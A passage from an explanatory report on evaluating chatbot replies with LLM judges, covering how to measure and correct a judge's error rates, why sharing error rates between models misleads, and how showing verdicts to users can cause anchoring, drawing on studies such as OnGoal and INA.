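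A judge can also drift when nobody has deliberately changed it, for instance when a provider updates the underlying model. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) reports that people at Netflix rescore about 300 of the judge's cases every week. If their scores diverge from the judge's, the company recalibrates it, and a person has to approve any change to the rubric.

#### Google's advice on auditing judges

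*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part audit method that Google published in October 2026. The first part runs the judge several times on the same output, since large swings in its scores suggest an ambiguous rubric. The second compares the judge with human experts using measures that correct for chance, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test items are good. The third uses several judges, some of which score a single criterion each, and has at least two different models assess the same output.

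The second part addresses the same problem as the validation procedure above, but kappa doesn't show whether the judge is lenient or strict, as sensitivity and specificity do. Google's use of experts also suits some goals better than others. A recruiter could say whether a letter would impress an employer, but has no special authority on whether it reveals more than the applicant wanted.

The advice to use several judges needs more caution, because agreement between them is a weak reason to skip human review. Lagonsin reports that, according to Google, statistical consensus between models can help a team spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. This works if one model gets worse and the other doesn't, and disagreement between them is a good reason to ask a person. But judges often share mistakes, and two that start to accept the same kind of bad reply will agree as much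 as before. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) recommends reporting how far judges' errors overlap.

### Correcting the reported rate

Once a developer knows a judge's error rates, she can correct the overall pass rate it reports. Lee and colleagues use a formula that epidemiologists developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It rearranges the relation between the reported rate and the true rate:

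true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge that passed 800 of 1,000 replies, this gives

(0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

So the judge overstated the chatbot's success by about seven points. But a lenient judge can also understate success. With these error rates, the reported and true rates are equal at about 89%. Above that point, the judge wrongly fails more good replies than it wrongly passes bad ones. If 95% of the replies served the goal, the judge would report 92%.

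The formula corrects the average but doesn't change any individual verdict. Of the 800 replies that the judge passed, 691 served the goal, so a "met" verdict is right 86% of the time. This is the relevant figure for a user who has just seen a "met" verdict on her letter. The other 109 replies that passed make up 40% of the 273 that did not serve the goal, so if her letter misses her goal, there is a 40% chance that the judge will say it met it.

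#### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The 73% is an estimate, and the uncertainty comes from two places. The 1,000 replies are a sample of what the chatbot writes, and the judge's error rates come from a limited number of human ratings. Lee and colleagues combine these in one formula. Here n is the number of replies the judge assessed, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad replies that people rated in order to measure the judge:

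variance = [judged rate × (1 − judged rate) / n + (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval slightly so that it works better with few ratings. With 100 good and 100 bad human-rated replies, their method gives an interval of about 64% to 82%. With 100 good but only ten bad, the interval would be about 52% to 85%.

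More verdicts from the judge hardly help. Even with a million judged replies, the first interval would narrow only from 18 points to about 16, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human ratings. The final division also increases the variance, especially when the judge is weak. Here the variance is divided by 0.55² ≈ 0.30, which more than triples it. For a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 25%, it would be divided by 0.04, a 25-fold increase.

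Lee and colleagues suggest rating about ten replies of each kind first, then using the results to divide the remaining ratings between good and bad replies. Their rule minimises uncertainty about the average, and for this judge it would divide 200 ratings into about 83 of bad replies and 117 of good ones. A developer who plans to show single verdicts to users may want more of the bad replies, since she needs them to estimate specificity, and so how often users will be misled.

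In simulations with 1,000 judged replies and 200 human ratings, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate. The method also removed most of the bias in a test on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. However, its intervals in that test were still 18 to 27 points wide.

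#### When people's ratings are enough

A developer with 200 human ratings could instead ignore the judge and report the share of replies that people passed. If the 200 were a random sample and the true rate were 73%, the margin of error would be about 6 points. The corrected estimate in the example has a margin of about 9 points, although it draws on 1,000 extra verdicts. Lee and colleagues found the same thing on Chatbot Arena, where none of their seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human ratings alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the judge to help, and higher still if the true rate is far from 50%. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

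Another method can get some value from a weaker judge. PPI++ starts with the human pass rate in a random sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the replies and on the sample:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is no better than guessing, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human ratings. In the example, λ would be about 0.68. If people passed 73% of the sample while the judge passed 78% of it and 80% of all the replies, the estimate would be 73% + 0.68 × 2 points, or about 74%. The margin of error would be about 5 points, slightly smaller than with human ratings alone.

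The older correction formula, however, stays accurate if the share of good replies changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A developer could therefore measure these two rates once and reuse them every month, whereas PPI++ needs human ratings from each new set of replies. Reusing the rates could save thousands of ratings over a year.

### Sharing one set of ratings between chatbots

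Fiedler warns that when a judge's error rates differ between two chatbots, a developer who corrects both chatbots' scores with the same rates can make the comparison worse and reach a confident but wrong conclusion.

In the earlier example of favouritism, the judge reported rates of 82% and 84% for two equally good chatbots, because it passed 30% of the first one's bad replies and 40% of the second's. If the developer measured the judge only on the first chatbot, where its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity 70%, the corrected rates would be:

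first chatbot: (0.82 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 80%

second chatbot: (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) ≈ 83%

The true difference is zero, but the uncorrected estimate is 2 points and the "corrected" estimate is about 3. The formula divides any mismatch by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J). A J of 0.65 multiplies the mismatch by only about 1.5, but a J of 0.2 would multiply it by five.

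Fiedler found much larger errors with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered maths and biology exam questions from a set called MMLU-Pro. The questions have known answers, so the true difference between the models was known. The table shows Gemma's apparent lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
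| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ with separate ratings | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval that ruled out a lead for that model. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified the better model, but its interval also excluded the true difference.

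Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. A large difference is a strong reason not to share ratings between models, but a small one is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In maths, the J values were 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval for the difference included zero, yet applying the shared correction still produced a clear winner between two models that were practically equal. Measuring J for each model also requires human ratings for each, which partly offsets the reduction in rating work.

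A new version of the same chatbot raises the same problem. If an update makes the applicant's letters more fluent, the judge may miss more of their failures, and the error rates measured last spring will no longer apply. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

PersTurnBench depends on a similar assumption, that a judge that agrees with users about one chatbot's replies will also agree with them about other models' replies. Wang and colleagues tested their judge on one chatbot's replies, which users had rated, then used it to score new models' replies to 300 of the same requests, with no new ratings from users. The judge scored Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That ranking may be right, but the judge's errors may not be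 the same for every model. Wang and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to screen models before a user study, not to replace one.

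## Showing the verdicts to the user

Showing users a verdict may change how they read the reply beside it. Whether the display helps therefore depends on how people respond to it, especially whether they still notice when the judge is wrong.

### OnGoal's display

Coscia and colleagues built OnGoal's display into an ordinary chat window so that people could keep their usual habits. Small marks under each user message show the goals the system found in it. A row of marks under each reply shows the verdicts, with green if the reply confirms a goal, red if it contradicts the goal and yellow if it ignores it. Clicking a verdict opens the judge's explanation and highlights the quoted evidence in the reply in the same colour.

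A panel beside the chat has three tabs. The goals tab lists the current goals and has controls for managing them. The timeline tab shows each goal as a line running down the conversation, with an icon for each verdict. Two lines join where the system has merged their goals. The events tab gives the same history in words.

The user can click a goal in the list to see it alone, with the replies that the judge has checked against it. She can then highlight the evidence in every reply, key phrases, sentences that are similar across replies, or sentences unlike any others. If the job applicant chose "use a plain tone", she could see whether an inflated phrase from her first letter was still in her third.

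### The user study

Twenty people took part in the study, ten with OnGoal and ten with a plain chat interface. Their median age was 23, and 16 were students, mostly in computing. They had 15 minutes to get GPT to write a five-paragraph article of tips on a weekend trip or on hosting an event. The article had to satisfy two bosses:

| | First boss | Second boss |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Informal and conversational | Formal and technical |
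| Persuasion | Storytelling and emotional appeal | Research and evidence |
| Imagery | Rich imagery and creative metaphors | Facts over figurative language |

Both groups could see the six goals throughout, but only the OnGoal group saw the verdicts. After each reply, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well it satisfied one randomly chosen goal, how consistently the replies so far had satisfied that goal, and how confident they were. After the task, they could review these ratings without time pressure.

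| Average | Plain chat | OnGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Effort of reviewing earlier replies | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Goals confirmed, out of 6 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Goals contradicted | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Goals ignored | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Seconds spent reading | 66.5 | 56.8 |
| Seconds spent evaluating the latest reply | 29.8 | 34.1 |
| Seconds spent reviewing earlier replies | 19.7 | 24.4 |

The clearest result is that the work felt easier with OnGoal. Coscia and colleagues treat a difference as significant if the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, and those for mental demand don't. The intervals for reviewing effort overlap slightly (2.5 to 3.9 and 1.7 to 2.6), but the researchers call this evidence strong too.

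The number of goals met did not rise. These counts seem to come from OnGoal's own judge, and the researchers don't report any other ratings of the articles, so the study could have missed an improvement that the judge didn't detect. The task also left little room for improvement, because an article that is formal throughout can't also be conversational.

In their abstract, Coscia and colleagues write that OnGoal users spent less time and effort achieving their goals. The results support the claim about effort but not the claim about time. OnGoal users spent about 10 seconds less on reading but about 9 seconds more on evaluating and reviewing combined. The average times for the three activities add up to 116 seconds for plain chat and 115 for OnGoal. When participants went back over their reviews after the task, OnGoal users took 30 seconds and plain chat users took 17.

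The extra checking surprised the researchers, who had expected people to leave it to the system. They compare it to research on learning in which slower review improves understanding. That may partly explain it, but OnGoal users also had more to look at, and one participant described spending a lot of effort on disagreements with the system.

The display also seems to have changed how people wrote their prompts. Participants with plain chat often put every goal into one long opening message and repeated it when the reply disappointed them. OnGoal users more often asked for a change to a particular part of the article, such as adding imagery where it would fit naturally. Seeing which goal a reply had missed plausibly helped them make these specific requests, but the requests hadn't increased the number of goals met after three to five turns.

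OnGoal users rated the accuracy of the verdicts at 2.9 out of 5 and the accuracy of the inferred goals at 4.1. One participant noticed that the judge used some of the same evidence for both "confirm" and "ignore". Another was confused by an "ignore" verdict because the part of the reply they cared about did satisfy the goal. The study had no expert labels, so nobody knows how many of the disputed verdicts were wrong. People can also check an inferred goal more easily than a verdict, by comparing it with what they wrote.

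Participants rated the explanations most useful for evaluating a reply, with an average of 4.2, and the single-goal view most useful for reviewing earlier replies, at 3.8. The timeline got 3 and the events tab 2. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 7, so even the explanations were only just above the midpoint. This task had a few fixed goals and little history to review, so the timeline and events tab might do better in a long conversation with changing goals.

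### Learning or anchoring

The OnGoal group's average rating for how well a reply satisfied a goal was 4.5, compared with 4.1 for the plain-chat group, although the judge had not confirmed more goals for the OnGoal group. The OnGoal group also agreed with the judge more often. In the plain-chat group, average confidence was 4.2 whether or not people's ratings matched the hidden verdict. In the OnGoal group, it was 4.7 when they agreed with the verdict and 3.5 when they disagreed. The 3.5 is uncertain, with an interval from 2.4 to 4.6, but the 4.7 is clearly higher than the plain-chat group's 4.2.

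One participant first decided that a reply had missed a goal, then changed the answer to yes after reading the examples the judge had quoted. This could be learning, because if those examples did satisfy the goal, the participant had overlooked them at first.

Anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, could also explain this. If the applicant sees a green mark beside "Explain the gap in employment" before she reads the letter, she may be more willing to accept "family reasons" as an explanation. Learning and anchoring would both make people agree with the judge more often and feel more confident when they did, so we can't tell from OnGoal's results which one occurred.

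A larger experiment confirms that visible suggestions change people's ratings. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions strongly influenced people's choices and made them more confident, but not faster. Failures on simple comprehension checks did not change significantly, so people had not stopped reading. Because the themes were open to interpretation, the experiment can't establish whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse.

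#### Why these ratings can't validate the judge

If people see the judge's verdict before they rate a reply, they partly copy it. Suppose that 100 letters miss their goal and the judge fails 60 of them. Raters who haven't seen the verdicts recognise all 100 failures, so the judge's specificity is 60%. If other raters see the verdicts and accept 20 of the 40 wrong passes, they count only 80 failures. The judge's measured specificity is then 60 out of 80, or 75%, although its verdicts haven't changed.

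Schroeder and colleagues found this kind of inflation in practice. When they scored a model against labels that people had chosen with its help, its measured performance rose significantly.

Hiding the verdicts from raters keeps the judge's scores from influencing their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated work that participants had produced with AI, without knowing the judge's scores or which model had helped. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the raters' average for image generation, but a discouraging 0.17 and 0.16 for the two writing tasks, outreach messages and inventing acronyms.

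#### An experiment to tell them apart

An experiment could separate learning from anchoring by showing people some wrong verdicts. Researchers would need replies whose correct verdict is known, such as letters with a word limit or letters on which several careful raters had agreed without seeing a verdict. Each participant would rate some replies with no verdict, some with a correct one and some with a wrong one, in random order. The table gives invented results for two groups.

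| Verdict on the screen | People who learn from the verdict: correct ratings | People who anchor on it: correct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong | 74% | 60% |

Correct verdicts help both groups equally, so the difference between the groups shows only when a verdict is wrong. Some participants should also see the highlighted evidence without a verdict. If the evidence alone helped them as much, a designer could leave the verdict out and avoid much of the anchoring.

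The difference matters most when the judge is lenient. If it caught only 25% of bad replies, people who anchor would rate about 68% of bad replies correctly (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 60%), compared with 75% without the display. People who learn would improve slightly, to 78%.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong suggestions, and sceptics were more accurate. This shows that people can follow a wrong suggestion even when the question has a right answer. But everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the errors people would have made without them.

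### Live feedback in other settings

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) scored a chatbot on six traits, including empathy and sycophancy, using its activations, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In the main part of the study, 246 people chatted for ten minutes and then rated the chatbot's traits. Some saw no scores, some saw a chart based only on the chatbot's initial instructions, and some saw a chart that changed after each message and included a history of the scores.

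People with either chart gave ratings closer to the chatbot's average scores than people without one, by 0.36 standard deviations. The changing chart was better than the fixed one by 0.32. However, Karny and colleagues measured accuracy against the same scores that the changing chart displayed, so people could do well by reading the chart. They reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, which required more than reading off one number. But the display included each trait's history, so participants could have estimated the average by eye. In a better test, participants would predict something that wasn't on the screen, such as how the chatbot would respond to a new message.

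One participant ignored the changing chart, read the replies and gave the chatbot the highest possible score for empathy. The internal score was negative on every turn, so the rating counted as the largest possible error, even though the replies seemed supportive. Activations might reveal a tendency that doesn't show in the text, but they are the wrong standard for most stated goals. The applicant will send her employer the letter, so its tone has to be judged from the words.

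Another participant relied on the fixed chart and rated the chatbot as mildly sycophantic, although its later scores pointed strongly towards honesty. An old verdict on a cover letter could mislead the applicant in the same way. Each verdict should be clearly attached to its own draft, so that an applicant whose second letter met the word limit doesn't assume that the third does too.

In this study, only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour. In OnGoal, by contrast, participants were more confident when they agreed with a visible verdict. Watching a chart keep changing may remind people how unpredictable a chatbot is, whereas people who see a green mark have a definite answer.

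#### Checking activity against a stated intention

*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes INA, an assistant for people who get distracted at their computers. INA is the closest system to a live judge of stated goals, though it monitors the user instead of a chatbot. The user types an intention, such as "study", and INA asks up to two questions to make it more specific. Every two seconds, a language model compares the screen with the intention. If the user seems to have been off task for four seconds, INA displays a polite reminder and repeats it every 30 seconds. It praises users when they return to the task.

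The researchers tested INA on about 77 hours of recorded activity. Asking the clarifying questions raised accuracy from 80.5% to 87.1%, and simulated user corrections raised it to 87.8%. The full system detected 75.5% of the off-task moments, and 95.9% of the moments it flagged were off task.

The second figure would be lower in ordinary use, because people in the test were off task about 44% of the time. The published figures imply that INA wrongly flagged about 2.5% of on-task moments. If someone was off task only 10% of the time, nearly a quarter of the flagged moments would be false alarms at that error rate.

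Twenty-two people then spent a week each with INA, a simple reminder and a program that only recorded their activity. INA estimated that they were off task 10.4% of the time when using it, compared with 16.6% with the simple reminder. This comparison has the same weakness as the counts of goals met in OnGoal, because the model that sent the alerts also measured their effect. The users' own ratings are better evidence. Users rated how well their activity matched their intention at 4.44 out of 5 with INA and 4.23 with the reminder. These ratings correlated only weakly (−0.20) with the model's estimate of time off task.

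INA also disrupted people's work more than the other two programs did. It scored 3.09 on a 5-point scale where lower scores mean more disruption, while the others each scored 3.91. In interviews, 41% of participants complained about interruptions or added effort. Choi and colleagues suggest letting users adjust how readily the alerts appear.

#### Goal reminders in meetings

*Are We On Track?* (Chen, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2025) compared a quiet display with direct questions. The researchers asked 15 employees of a technology company for recordings of their meetings and played parts of them back with two prototypes from Microsoft's research group. One prototype listed the meeting's apparent goals in a sidebar and connected them to the topics under discussion. The other interrupted with a question when the meeting had no clear goal or had drifted from its goal.

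Six people said they would overlook or ignore the sidebar. Six also accepted its list of goals at first and found mistakes only when the interviewer asked them to look again. The questions were harder to ignore and led 13 people to ask what the meeting was trying to achieve, but some found them intrusive. Six people were sensitive to mistakes in the questions, and one imagined telling the assistant, "you think you know, but no, you're wrong".

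This suggests that people may examine an interruption more critically than a quiet list. But participants watched recordings and imagined what they would do, so the study can't show whether either prototype improves a meeting. Interruptions may also matter less in a chat, because a meeting carries on while people read the screen, whereas a chatbot waits for the user after each reply. A verdict can appear then without interrupting anyone.

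### Why users seldom correct a system

Showing users the verdicts could let them correct the judge's mistakes, but experience with chatbots suggests that many won't. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a data set of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained feedback on a reply. Some of the other conversations probably needed none. Much of the feedback that users did give was vague, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

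The researchers interviewed 16 people about what stops them from giving better feedback and identified four barriers:

- Common ground: the chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user starts again or finishes the work alone.
- Verifiability: checking a reply takes so much effort that the user just skims it.
- Communication: the user knows that something is wrong but can't explain it.
- Informativeness: the user gives too little detail for the chatbot to fix the problem.

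A list of goals with verdicts could help with all four. The applicant wouldn't need to repeat her word limit or count the words, and she could click "use a plain tone" instead of describing what was wrong. But if the judge is unreliable, she has to check both the letter and the verdict.

Sharma and colleagues also built a chat interface with tools for giving feedback. Users could highlight part of a reply and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or get help with wording a request. Twenty people did one writing task with this interface and another with ChatGPT. With the new interface, 58% of their feedback referred to the goal, compared with 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% said what to change, compared with 66%. They also wrote more than twice as much per message with the new interface.

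As in the OnGoal study, the better communication did not measurably improve the result. Participants rated the final text's quality 3.91 out of 5 with the new interface and 3.87 with ChatGPT, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. Both studies were small and short, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

### Choosing what to display

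These studies support some ways of displaying goal verdicts better than others. None of the researchers compared the options in the table one at a time using real goal verdicts, so "tested" here means only that people used the feature in a study.

| Display choice | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence beside the verdict | Tested as part of OnGoal | Users found explanations useful, but nobody measured whether they caught more of the judge's errors |
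| An "unclear" state | Proposed | OnGoal users complained about verdicts that didn't fit |
| Alerts only for failures | Partly tested | INA's alerts may have helped people focus, but INA also gave praise |
| User override | Tested in INA, proposed for chatbot replies | People used it, with mixed views on whether it helped |
| Stated error rates | Proposed | None of these interfaces had them |

#### Evidence beside the verdict

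For the goal about the employment gap, the display could put the letter's phrase, "family reasons", next to the applicant's statement that she was looking after her father. She could then see the problem even if the judge missed it. If there is nothing to quote, the display could show the word count or a note that the judge found nothing relevant.

Showing the evidence first and revealing the verdict after a click could reduce anchoring. This is also only a proposal, and people in a hurry might dislike the extra step. The highlighting needs a label too, because it marks only what the judge quoted, and some OnGoal users thought it showed where the chatbot had focused its attention.

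#### An "unclear" state

OnGoal has no label for a verdict that could reasonably go either way. After the applicant's second letter, a display with an "unclear" state could look like this:

| Goal | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it under 250 words | Met | 235 words |
| Use a plain tone | Met | No inflated phrases found |
| Explain the gap in employment from 2022 to 2024 | Unclear | "took two years away from work for family reasons" |

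The display could then show her a question about whether that phrase reveals as much as she wants an employer to know. Her answer would decide the verdict and make the goal more precise for the next draft. INA's clarifying questions greatly improved accuracy, which suggests that such answers can be valuable. However, some users disliked answering questions at the start of every session.

The system also needs a rule for when to label a verdict unclear. It could run the judge several times and use the label if the results are split, but this would miss cases where the judge is consistently wrong. It could also use the label whenever a goal has more than one reasonable reading, such as "add more detail". But if half the verdicts were unclear, the applicant would have little reason to look at them.

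#### Alerts only for failures

Marking only the failures would keep the display short and draw attention to what needs fixing. One OnGoal user reported being surprised by red marks and wanting to click on them. Participants in Chen and colleagues' meeting study also wanted interruptions saved for serious problems, such as a long digression.

Users may take the absence of an alert to mean that the reply has no problems. INA missed about a quarter of the off-task moments in its test, and a lenient judge of cover letters could miss far more. A short line such as "4 goals checked, 1 problem found" would show how many goals the judge had considered, and the full list could be one click away. If the applicant decides to exceed the word limit, she should be able to turn off that alert without deleting the goal.

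#### User override

Correcting a verdict should take as little work as possible. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag it. INA's users only have to press "correct" or "incorrect", and they can add a comment. During the trial, 19 people used the buttons 161 times, and 31% of their responses were "incorrect". People chose which alerts to respond to, so this figure isn't INA's error rate.

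A user might press a single "incorrect" button for different reasons. The applicant might think that the judge misread the letter, that the list misstates her goal, or that the goal no longer matters to her. The display could offer these reasons as three short options, since only the first is an error in the verdict.

INA uses corrections to adjust its later judgments but keeps them for only a day, and some participants were frustrated at having to repeat them. A longer memory would help, but it might make the judge less independent. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores can influence a model's new ones. It is safer to store the applicant's clarification, such as "mention my father", and leave the old verdicts out of the judge's prompt.

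Users are also likely to override false alarms more often than wrong "met" verdicts, because a user who trusts a wrong "met" verdict has no reason to object. If developers used overrides to adjust the judge, they could make it more lenient. In INA's test, simulated corrections of false alarms did not reduce the share of off-task moments it caught, but real users may also dismiss correct alerts they don't want. Because of this, and because users have already seen the verdicts, overrides can't replace ratings from people who haven't seen them.

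#### Stated error rates

An applicant can use the error rate to decide how carefully to check a verdict. Based on the earlier example of 1,000 replies, a note beside a verdict on tone could read, "In tests, 86 of 100 'met' verdicts were right, but 40 of 100 letters that missed the goal were also marked 'met'."

Nobody knows whether such a note would make people check more carefully. The sceptical participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught more errors, but they were sceptical already, and a note may not make other people so. The experiment with deliberately wrong verdicts could test this by showing the note to half of the participants. A developer who has no such figures, as with OnGoal, could at least label the verdicts as untested.
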